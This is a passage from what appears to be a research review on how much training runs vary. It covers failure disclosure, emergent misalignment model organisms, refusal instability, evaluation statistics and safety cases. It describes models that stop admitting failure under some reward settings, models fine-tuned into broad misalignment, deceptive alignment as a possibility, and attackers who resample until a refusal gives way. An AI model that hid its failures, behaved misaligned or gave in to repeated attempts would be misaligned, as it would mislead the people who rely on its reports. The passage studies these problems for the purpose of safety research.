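The case for low path dependence rests partly on grokking, in which a network does badly at an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact method. Hubinger argues that what happens in the long first phase doesn't affect where the network ends up. Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with drawing weights at random until the network fit the data. Both methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the steps of training have little effect on which solution the network reaches.

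*You Are What You Eat* (2025) takes a related approach and reasons from the data to the kind of solution that training prefers. It draws on a statistical theory in which the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln(n)

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss and λ measures complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a complexity of 50. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 135 and 435, so the simpler solution wins. With 100,000 examples they are about 10,058 and 9,576, and the more accurate one wins. The paper warns that a preference for simplicity could lead training to a crude and dangerous version of what developers want. The theory describes an idealised learner, however, and someone would need to know λ for each solution to use it as a forecast.

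As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of BERT, which performed equally well on familiar sentences but varied widely on unfamiliar ones. Hubinger also cited reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes works and sometimes fails. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

These examples mix two separate matters, which Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish at the end of their post. One is whether a model's state midway through training predicts its final state. The other is whether one run predicts another. Placing everything on a single scale from low to high assumes that when one kind of prediction works, the other does not, and they leave open whether this is true. Experiments described earlier, together with grokking, supply an example of every combination:

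| | Separate runs end up alike | Separate runs end up different |
|---|---|---|
| **The middle of a run predicts its end** | The polite phrase with a rule, in Feng and colleagues | Image classifiers in Kwok and colleagues, whose solution is mostly settled early |
| **The middle does not predict the end** | Grokking | Failure disclosure in Feng and colleagues |

A single scale from low to high path dependence is therefore inadequate. Failure disclosure fits it least well. The training recipe does not determine it, and neither do early accidents, since runs that shared their first half still differed widely at the end. Developers therefore can't count on uniform results, as they could under low path dependence, or on early checks, as they could under high path dependence.

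*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (Kirk, 2023) compares BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model that was pretrained for much longer. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task often have a loss barrier between them, while copies of RoBERTa do not. Kirk infers that fine-tuning gives consistent results only when pretraining has nearly stopped improving the model. The largest language models stop pretraining well before that point, so their fine-tuning should be path-dependent.

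Kwok and colleagues later found that more pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. This counts against this explanation because they compared checkpoints from the same pretraining run, which removes other differences between models. Kirk's conclusion about large models may still be right, but the length of pretraining is not enough to establish it.

Zhang and colleagues found a case where the path taken during training seemed to have little effect on the final model's alignment. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, hoping that one would lead to a less misaligned solution. None gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower training loss. All the runs used the same pretrained model and dataset, so the result is evidence only about that setup.

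One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* was ready to bet that most current architectures have almost no path dependence, because results replicate so well. Another wrote that path dependence probably varies between training processes, and that developers could choose a process partly by how path-dependent it is. The evidence since then favours the second view. Loss and average scores do replicate well, but that doesn't mean that behaviour the training score doesn't measure will replicate too.

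Behaviour that the training data does not determine can still be the same in every run. Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to separate red shapes of one kind from blue shapes of another. It could use either colour or shape, but it always uses colour. Deceptive alignment might appear in nearly all runs of a training recipe, in nearly none, or in some, and developers cannot work out which from either general argument.

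### Forecasting one run or many

Even if the path taken during training did not affect which solutions were likely, a single run could still be unpredictable. If training resembles a random draw among the solutions that fit the training data, as the work by Mingard and colleagues suggests, then theory could at best give the odds of each solution. Forecasting the distribution of outcomes is often easier than forecasting a single run.

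Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two parts of a forecast's error. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

(forecast − average outcome)² + variance between runs

Knowing the recipe better can reduce the first term but not the second. The second term is small for the loss. Thomas's three seeds gave losses within about 1% of one another, so a good forecast of the average loss is also a good forecast of the next run's loss.

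For failure disclosure, variation between runs is the larger source of error. The 20 main runs by Feng and colleagues are enough to estimate their recipe's average to within about 4 points, but someone who knew that average exactly would still typically miss the next run's result by 18.5 points, the standard deviation across runs. A range is more informative than a single number. If the next run is no different in kind from the first 20, it has about a 90% chance of landing between their lowest and highest results, 26% and 90%. Making this forecast requires enough repeated runs but no theory of training.

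Distributions may also be easier to extrapolate to larger models. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the share of successful runs rises gradually with model size. Where this happens, a developer could fit a curve to the share in small models and extend it to larger ones, but still couldn't tell which of the larger runs would succeed.

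## Ways to make training outcomes more consistent

Developers can also make training runs more alike, which makes it easier to forecast how a model will disclose its failures. Longer warm-up, wider networks and lower learning rates make training as a whole less sensitive to small differences, while other methods protect particular behaviour or combine several runs. Deterministic kernels do not make runs more alike, since they only repeat one outcome.

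### Anchoring to the starting model

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation in failure disclosure with reference anchoring, a penalty for moving away from the model that reinforcement learning started from. Runs that stay close to the same starting model stay close to one another. With this method, the developer does not need to list the behaviours to preserve.

A frozen copy of the starting model computes a probability for every token that the model in training writes. If the frozen copy gives a token the probability p₀ and the current model gives it p, the penalty is

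p₀/p − ln(p₀/p) − 1

The penalty is zero when p equals p₀. If p₀ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.31 when p falls to 0.25 and 6.7 when it falls to 0.05. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, the penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Feng and colleagues multiplied it by 0.04, a coefficient they fixed before seeing any results, and applied it only to wrong answers in a valid format.

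| Model and task | Standard deviation of disclosure | Average disclosure | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, number puzzles, 20 runs | 18.9 → 8.9 points | 63% → 68% | −6.0 points |
| 1.5 billion weights, shortest path, 20 runs | 70% lower | Somewhat lower, but within chance | −8.3 points |
| 7 billion weights, number puzzles, 19 runs | 28.1 → 9.0 points | 32% → 80% | +6.9 points |

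The result for the larger model is fairly well supported. Feng and colleagues first compared 11 pairs of runs, with and without the penalty, then trained eight more pairs the same way and again saw the narrowing. The gain in success is less certain, because the interval runs from 1 to 13 points and the result comes from a single model and task.

In the small models, part of the benefit could come from slower learning. Disclosure rates spread apart as training goes on, and the anchored models had made less progress by step 300. The unanchored runs had about the same average success at step 150 as the anchored models had at step 300, and the standard deviation of their disclosure rates was then 13.9 points. A developer who accepted that lower success could therefore get about half of the improvement in consistency by stopping unanchored training at step 150, and anchoring provided the other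 half. Feng and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and they say it does not fully separate the effect of slower learning from that of anchoring itself.

Anchoring every answer, including correct ones, lowered the standard deviation to 6.9 points but also reduced success by 8.4 points. Anchoring only the 16 tokens around the place where an admission could begin had no detectable effect, perhaps because those are under 2% of the tokens. Anchoring only the reasoning in failed attempts improved consistency about as much as the main method did, and reduced success by about as much. The model learns the task from these same attempts, which may be why it is hard to improve consistency without reducing success.

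The penalty also has to start early. Feng and colleagues continued each of ten anchored runs several times from its halfway point, with the penalty on or off. Keeping it on halved the spread among continuations of the same run and lowered success from 39% to 34%. When they added the penalty halfway through ordinary runs, the reduction in spread was not distinguishable from chance.

### Consistent behaviour can be bad behaviour

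Disclosure is perfectly consistent if no model ever admits failure. Anchoring preserves whatever the starting model does, so it helps only if that model already behaves well. On the number puzzles, anchoring barely changed average disclosure in the small models. It raised disclosure substantially at 7 billion weights because the penalty preserved a tendency to admit failure that ordinary training had weakened.

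Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that a simulated robot's controller is consistent but useless if it always does the same thing. Their method pulls every run towards choosing actions at random. Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.8, and another run values them the other way round. At a temperature of 0.05, each run picks its higher-valued action 98% of the time, so the two runs nearly always act differently. At a temperature of 1, each picks its higher-valued action only 55% of the time. The runs then choose each action with similar probability, but they make little use of what they have learned.

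To limit this drawback, Hussing and colleagues raise the temperature only where the value estimates are unreliable. Each run keeps two estimates of every action's value, and the method treats disagreement between them as a sign that other runs would disagree too. Across 18 tasks with ten seeds each, this reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, with no loss of performance at a well-chosen setting. The strongest setting reduced performance by about 5% with one learning algorithm and over 10% with another. The runs also needed more practice to learn.

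How much a drift penalty hinders learning depends on how unfamiliar the new task is. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on bad legal advice. A drift penalty cut harmful answers to unrelated questions from 25% to 2%. But the same penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. It scored 0% to 1% on the three versions with swapped meanings, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty. The penalty did not reduce performance when the task was answering questions in Faroese.

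Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the aligned model does. This removed 94% of the emergent misalignment on average and didn't prevent the model from learning any of the tasks. But most of their scores come from a single run, so they don't show whether a method makes runs more alike.

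### Rewarding the behaviour directly

A developer who knows which behaviour to protect can reward it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring answers to factual questions. When every answer that was not correct scored −1, "I don't know" scored the same as a false answer, and the model almost stopped saying it. When "I don't know" scored 0 instead, the model kept using it. For a model with 8 billion weights that could consult documents, the second method reduced false answers from 48% to 19%, but it also reduced correct answers from 52% to 44%.

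The size of the reward is critical. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" scores r, a guess that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average. Guessing therefore pays only if

p > (1 + r)/2

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained a 2-billion-weight model that got about 47% of medical exam questions right, so its guesses earned about −0.06 on average. When the reward for saying "I don't know", r, was −0.25, the model said it for 7% of questions. This rose to 78% with r at 0 and 100% with r at 0.3. A larger model that answered more questions correctly changed much more gradually as r increased.

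Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears in the model's answers. On mathematics problems, the small model said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, and the reward had no effect. Feng and colleagues found the same limit in programming tasks, where a reward for admitting failure could not bring back admissions that the model no longer produced. Their puzzle recipe generates 9,600 answers per run, so if a model admits failure once in 100,000 answers, there is a 91% chance that a run contains no admission to reward.

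Supervised examples can restore the behaviour, but they can also reduce the number of correct answers. After Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on examples of "I don't know" before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. They point out that it gave half as many wrong answers as the original model. But it got 35% right and 26% wrong, while reinforcement learning without those examples produced 66% right and 34% wrong. Correct answers were therefore 31 points lower, and wrong answers only 8 points lower. The two runs used different values of r and the test had only about 100 questions, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

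These results concern the average rate of a behaviour, and do not show whether rewarding it also reduces the variation between seeds. Rewarding a behaviour directly also requires a reliable way to score it. Scoring is easy for an arithmetic puzzle with a checkable answer, but much harder for expressing the right amount of doubt in a conversation.

### Stopping early

Unwanted behaviour sometimes appears only after a model has learned most of its task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps while fine-tuning on insecure code, then looked for the latest checkpoint whose alignment was not significantly worse than after training on secure code. Emergent misalignment had appeared in seven combinations of model and seed. In five of them, stopping at that checkpoint avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task learning. In the other two, stopping there kept 87% and 75% of the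 task learning.

The right stopping point can differ between seeds. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who reused the first seed's stopping point would have trained the second run for too long. Early stopping therefore requires testing every run as it proceeds.

"Not significantly worse" is also a weak standard of safety. One complete run of Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.99 points of alignment on the ten-point scale and still passed, with a p-value of 0.051. Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes makes this problem worse, because a harmful checkpoint can be selected after passing a single test by chance. Stopping early may also leave some of the misalignment in place. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, although this was not true of DeepSeek-V3.1.

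Early stopping fails when the task is close to the unwanted behaviour. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared on average after 39% of the task learning, and no model could keep 90% of that learning without becoming misaligned. Developers also cannot use early stopping if their fine-tuning service provides no checkpoints. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

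### Combining several runs

An ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several models before choosing an answer, can reduce churn (disagreement between models trained in separate runs). In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) found churn of about 8% between image classifiers that were each about 92% accurate. Suppose the probability of "cat" for some image is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model answers "cat" when that probability is above 0.5. Two single models then disagree about 43% of the time. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, and two such ensembles disagree about 27% of the time.

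The same approach works for models that write text. *Reducing Model Jitter* (2022), a study of a system that translates users' requests into commands, averages the models' probabilities for each next token. The drawback is that every model in the ensemble must run each time someone uses the system.

Distillation avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble by training one model to imitate the predictions of others. In co-distillation, two models train side by side and also learn from each other's predictions, and the developer then keeps one. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that this cut churn by 35%, about as much as an ensemble of two, without increasing the computation needed to run the final system. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got less churn from their version of co-distillation than from training an ensemble and then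 distilling it.

A developer replacing an existing model can use the old one as the teacher, as *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) proposes, so that users notice fewer unnecessary changes. But if the old model came from an unlucky run, the new one will tend to copy its peculiarities.

These methods mainly address the variation between training runs on the same data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) distinguishes this variation from the churn, or change in predictions, that arises when a developer retrains on a different sample of data. An ensemble of models trained with different seeds on one dataset cannot average out the effects of which examples happened to be in that dataset.

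Averaging the weights of several runs takes even less compute and gives a single model of ordinary size. This works only if there is no high loss barrier between the runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to random guessing, while averaging worked well for models that had continued training from a shared pretrained model.

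Even for fine-tuned models, the benefits of averaging can be small. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four runs of a model that ranks search results and improved its scores by 0.001 and 0.003, close to the noise between runs. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), two seeds of a decision-making model disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, and the average of two seeds differed from each of them on 5.2%, with no measurable gain in accuracy. The 5.2% figure does not show that averaging makes outcomes more consistent, because an average is expected to be closer to its members than they are to each other. Testing consistency would require comparing two averages made from entirely separate runs.

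Developers can also average checkpoints from a single run. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that this steadies both total scores and individual answers during pretraining. Averaging smooths fluctuations within that run but does not make the run more similar to other runs.

### Choosing the best run

Many developers respond to variation by training several models and keeping the best. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends running several seeds on the most promising settings, but warns that some of the apparent gain may come from repeatedly sampling evaluation noise. Selection can produce a better model, but the next run of the same recipe will be just as unpredictable.

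The chosen model's score is also too high on average. Suppose ten models all have a true disclosure rate of 0.63, and each is tested on 100 failed attempts, which gives a random error with a standard deviation of roughly 0.05. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed score will average about 0.63 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.71, even though the chosen model is no better than the others. Testing it again on new questions would give about 0.63.

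When the models really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If both the true differences and the errors follow bell curves, that part is

true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Two cases from earlier experiments lie near opposite ends of this scale. Jordan's image classifiers had a true standard deviation of 0.033 points and an observed one of 0.15, so only about 5% of the best run's lead over the average is real. The best of ten runs would appear 0.23 points better than average but would actually be about 0.01 points better. For failure disclosure, the observed standard deviation was 18.5 points and the measurement error about 3, so about 97% of the lead is real, and the best of ten runs would actually disclose failures about 28 points more often than the average run.

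Selection is therefore an effective but expensive way to get one model that admits its failures, provided the developer selects by disclosure and not by puzzle score. The measure of disclosure also has to be sound, because a developer who used Feng and colleagues' phrase detector would partly be selecting models for their wording.

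## What a test of one model says about the training recipe

If a developer trains ten models and keeps the one that most often admits failure, a fresh test can show how that model behaves, but it reveals little about what an eleventh run would produce.

### Two claims from one test

An evaluation can support a claim about one set of weights, such as "this model admits 63% of its failures", or about a training recipe, such as "models trained this way admit 63% of their failures on average". Testers need to ask one model enough questions to establish the first claim. The second requires testing models from several training runs, because a single run is a sample of one from the recipe no matter how many questions the model answers.

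Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction for BERT in *The MultiBERTs*. Researchers had written thousands of papers about BERT, mostly by testing a few published copies, so it was unclear which findings held for its training procedure in general. Sellam's team therefore pretrained the model 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them at one task and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training set-up may partly explain these two exceptions.

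Someone who downloads a finished model and uses it unchanged needs only claims about that model. But Choi and colleagues point out that many deployed models are new runs of a published recipe. A fine-tuning service runs the same procedure for each customer, and a company may retrain its model whenever new data arrive. These cases require claims about the recipe. Safety research often does too, because its conclusions are meant to apply to models that nobody has trained yet.

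### The two parts of the error

Suppose a recipe's average disclosure rate is p, and testers score n failed attempts by a model from one run. Their result can miss p because this run differs from the average run, and because they saw only n attempts. The variances add:

variance of the score ≈ σ² + p(1 − p)/n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rate across runs. More questions shrink only the second term.

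In the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, 20 runs that differed only in their seeds had an average disclosure rate of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.189. (That figure comes from a second round of testing; the first gave 0.185.) With 500 failures, the sampling error is √(0.63 × 0.37/500), or about 0.02. The total error is almost entirely due to the run:

| Failures scored | Sampling error | Total error in the recipe's average |
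|---|---|---|
| 50 from one run | 0.068 | 0.201 |
| 500 from one run | 0.022 | 0.190 |
| 5,000 from one run | 0.007 | 0.189 |
| 100 from each of 5 runs | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| 25 from each of 20 runs | 0.022 | 0.047 |

Testing one model on a hundred times as many questions reduces the total error by only 6%, but spreading the same 500 failures over five training runs more than halves it.

For other measurements, testing adds more noise than training does. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents to find a red ball in a grid, using 30 seeds for each of two network designs, and tested every saved model several times. About ten pairs of runs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. Many researchers instead report a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent has learned the task. Here, 76% of the variance in that verdict came from chance during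 testing, and detecting a 10-point difference would take about a hundred pairs. Longer tests would make the verdict more reliable without any further training, but they would hardly help with failure disclosure.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To find out whether a change in the recipe makes models more honest, a developer has to compare several runs of each version. The number of runs per version is approximately

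2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference between the averages. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

By this calculation, detecting a difference of 0.10 in failure disclosure takes about 56 runs of each version. Detecting the same difference in the share of puzzles solved, which has a standard deviation of 0.048, takes about 4. A handful of runs can therefore be enough to detect a change in skill but too few to detect an equally large change in honesty. With five runs of each version, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting a change in disclosure only if it is about 33 percentage points or larger.

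The formula is a normal approximation that treats the averages as following a bell curve and σ as known exactly. This is too optimistic with only four runs per version. A t-test, which accounts for estimating σ from the runs themselves, would need five runs per version. For disclosure, σ is the larger source of uncertainty. If the rates follow a bell curve, σ is probably between 0.144 and 0.276 based on 20 runs, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 33 to 120.

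### Rare bad runs

Sometimes the average matters less than the chance of a very bad run. The odds work as in random audits of training segments: if a share b of all runs is bad, k independent runs all turn out well with probability (1 − b)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on b is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs, none of them bad | 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs |
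|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound does not assume a bell curve, but the developer has to decide what counts as bad before seeing the results.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this calculation. Choi and colleagues used each of 36 recipes to fine-tune a detector of false answers 59 times, and counted a run as failed if its accuracy was below 0.70. The average was above 0.70 for 27 recipes, but 15 of those failed in more than one run in ten. The recipe that failed about one time in five, for example, averaged 0.88.

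They propose that developers publish a "recipe card" with the number of runs, the number that failed and an upper bound on the failure rate. Developers would set the passing score, the acceptable failure rate and the number of runs in advance, and count every run, including those they would normally discard. The standard is strict, since with 59 runs and a limit of 10%, a recipe with a true failure rate of 5% passes only about four times in ten.

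A model card's results apply only to the recipe and test it describes. One BERT recipe had no failures in 59 runs on its original task. When Choi and colleagues changed the training and test data from answers to dialogues, 20 of 29 runs failed. None of the roughly 300 published model descriptions they examined included a failure rate, and only three included results from more than one run.

### Error bars that leave out training

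A margin of error based on the number of test questions does not include the variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* how overlooking this misled them. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, and none of their versions scored higher than the original model. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions.

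The reported comparison puts the variation from training at about twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points. This understates the problem because it compares the range of three runs with a 95% margin. The standard deviations are 4.4 points for training and about 1.7 for sampling, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio of the variances is more than six.

Three runs can show that results vary from run to run, but they are too few to measure by how much. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's best estimate of the standard deviation is 4.4 points, but they calculate that the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. If it is 4.4, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each version. It would take 3 runs of each at the low end of the range and about 400 at the high end.

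In this case a behaviour was more consistent than accuracy, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues found. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the length of their reasoning hardly varied, but the share of answers that left out the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Researchers can't assume that either skills or habits will be the more stable.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry to an image competition, concludes that "single-seed significance is not replicability". With seed 42, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples lowered the error score by 0.010, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.020. The team then repeated the training with three new seeds, and the benefit of more data did not replicate. The interval had accounted only for the choice of test items, not the choice of seed.

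The emergent misalignment experiments by Schreiber and Goldstein include a similar case. With one seed, Llama-3.3-70B was 0.33 points less aligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). With the other seed, it was 0.37 points more aligned (p = 0.038). A researcher who ran only the second seed could have reported that insecure code improves this model's alignment.

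The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.18 for each result, so the 0.70 gap between the two results is about 2.8 times the standard error of their difference. This is stronger evidence of a real difference between seeds than any of the three models that Schreiber and Goldstein classify as inconsistent provides. It is still only suggestive, because a gap this large is more likely to occur by chance among eleven models than in a single one.

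### Refusals that change while the weights stay fixed

The word "seed" can also be confusing because it may refer to training or to the random choice of words in an answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model received every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled the answers as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

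These seeds controlled only how each model sampled its words. The weights never changed, so the experiment measured sampling randomness, not variation between training runs. Each of the four models came from a single run of a different recipe, and a retrained copy of any of them might refuse more or fewer requests.

Averaged over the models, the label changed for 24.9% of requests. Some of these changes were to or from partial compliance. The average falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

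Even at temperature zero, where the seed should have no effect, labels changed for 5% to 12% of requests. One likely cause is the rounding differences that arise when a server processes requests in batches. Another is the labelling model, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. This inconsistency accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed at temperature zero for one of the models, Qwen 2.5.

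Changes on individual requests have little effect on a model's overall refusal rate because most of them cancel out. If a coin toss decided between refusal and compliance on a quarter of the 876 requests, the overall rate would still vary by less than one percentage point between rounds of testing.

Testers who want to know how a model treats a particular request need repeated answers. For Llama 3.1, one answer matched the most common of the 20 labels for 92.5% of requests, and using ten answers raised the share to 97.8%. But judging safety by the most common label is lenient, since an attacker can ask again and needs only one harmful answer. For requests that a model complied with at least once in Larsen's tests, an attacker would typically need about two tries to get such an answer.

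### What official guidance covers

Official advice on evaluation statistics also deals mainly with finished models. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second is harder to estimate because the test questions are only a sample.

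NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, explains that the proposed method splits the variance in test results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. For example, models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. They answered individual questions more consistently in the set about tables, while their accuracy varied less from question to question in the set about logical fallacies. Neither part includes differences between training runs. This doesn't matter to an agency deciding whether to buy a particular model, but it means the margins of error don't apply to the training recipe.

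In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on NIST's draft guidance on running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and recommends choosing the number of questions and repeated trials by weighing statistical power against cost. It does not cover interpreting results or testing propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Failure disclosure is a propensity, so the advice excludes the kind of measurement that has varied most from run to run.

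*Measured or Real?* (2026) notes that Miller's 2024 formulas give standard errors for one evaluation setting. By contrast, a conference checklist reproduced in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction to state what the error bars cover, such as the starting weights or the choice of test data. Sellam and colleagues' method covers both. A computer repeatedly draws random sets of runs and test questions from those available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of these averages gives a margin of error for the recipe.

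### Models trained once to misbehave

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to be misaligned so they can study it, and call the result a model organism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 questions eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned, respectively.

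The 7.7-point gap between the financial and medical models would be more than four standard errors if the answers were independent. Many answers are to the same questions, so the evidence is weaker than that, but the financial model is probably still the more misaligned of the two. The gap is not enough to conclude that financial data generally causes more misalignment. If σ were 5 points, the difference between two runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a gap of 7.7 would be unremarkable.

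Some conclusions need only one run. A single misaligned model proves that its recipe can produce misalignment, and a single failure proves that a detection method can fail. But if a recipe is run once and produces a misaligned model, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of runs would do the same. Likewise, a method that detects misalignment in all 1,344 answers from one model has succeeded on only one model. Another run might produce a model that behaves differently or represents the same behaviour in another way.

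*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the average. This makes a fluke less likely to mislead readers, but publishing the three results as well would show how much the runs differ.

### The cost of repeated runs

Repeating a large training run dozens of times is usually too expensive. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford the 11 to 40 runs per version that their comparisons required, even though they were only fine-tuning. Expense is a good reason to publish results from one run, but it does not make those results evidence about the recipe. The simplest remedy is to limit the claim to the model tested.

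*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, argues that one seed can be enough if the measurements within that run are steady. In its example, scores varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 points across temperatures, and the guide infers that different seeds would also give similar results. That inference does not follow, because all the measurements come from the same weights. The guide limits its argument to quantities such as training speed, and says that claiming a 2-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning requires more seeds.

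Some recipes need only a few runs. In *CARE* (2026), which proposes a post-training method, three runs with different seeds all ended with a 45% win rate against GPT-4.1. A small pilot can identify such cases, although three matching results don't rule out a wider spread.

Where the spread is larger, several designs get more out of a fixed budget.

**Asking each model fewer questions.** Suppose one training run costs as much as scoring C failed attempts. The most efficient number of failures to score per run is

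√(C × p(1 − p)/σ²)

If C is 10,000, the disclosure figures give about 255. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another run.

If both versions of a recipe can start from the same pretrained model, Sellam and colleagues recommend comparing them pair by pair, so that differences between the starting models partly cancel out. If the results within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the comparison needs only a fifth as many runs as an unpaired one. Sharing a seed would probably help much less with failure disclosure, since a change in rounding alone was enough to make runs with the same seed diverge. Anyone can download the 25 BERT models and use them as starting points, so many studies can avoid pretraining their own.

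**Using each run in several comparisons.** After their discovery about seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos could still trust one of the effects they had studied, a difference of 6.9 points, even though it was smaller than the range between their three repeated runs. They had estimated it from 15 models that also differed in other ways, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance among so many.

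*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained models with three seeds and tested each model with three further seeds. This requires no more training than testing each model once, and it lets researchers estimate the variation from training separately from the variation from testing.

Extra runs with new seeds can be shorter than the original run. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) compared three ways of adjusting a robot's actions. It trained each method once for about 481,000 updates and twice more, with different seeds, for about 121,000. The two extra runs together took about half as many updates as the full run. With all three seeds, both methods that penalised large adjustments beat the one that put a hard limit on them. The extra runs also showed that the full runs could not establish which of the two better methods was best, because their order changed with the seed and the length of training.

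Short runs can miss variation that appears later. In the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, the standard deviation of failure disclosure was still only about 10 points at step 90. A developer who stopped the extra runs at step 90 and used that figure would plan for about 16 runs of each version, but comparing the versions at step 300 requires more than 50.

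## What run-to-run variation does to monitoring and safety cases

The number of training runs behind a result matters most when someone is deciding whether to release a model. Some developers support that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since included them in their safety policies. An AI safety case usually concerns one model, but some of its evidence often comes from other training runs.

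### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly chance of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. The scope describes the system and its permitted uses. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims.

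Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument, and expect developers to move down the list as models become more capable:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but restrictions and monitoring prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
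- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

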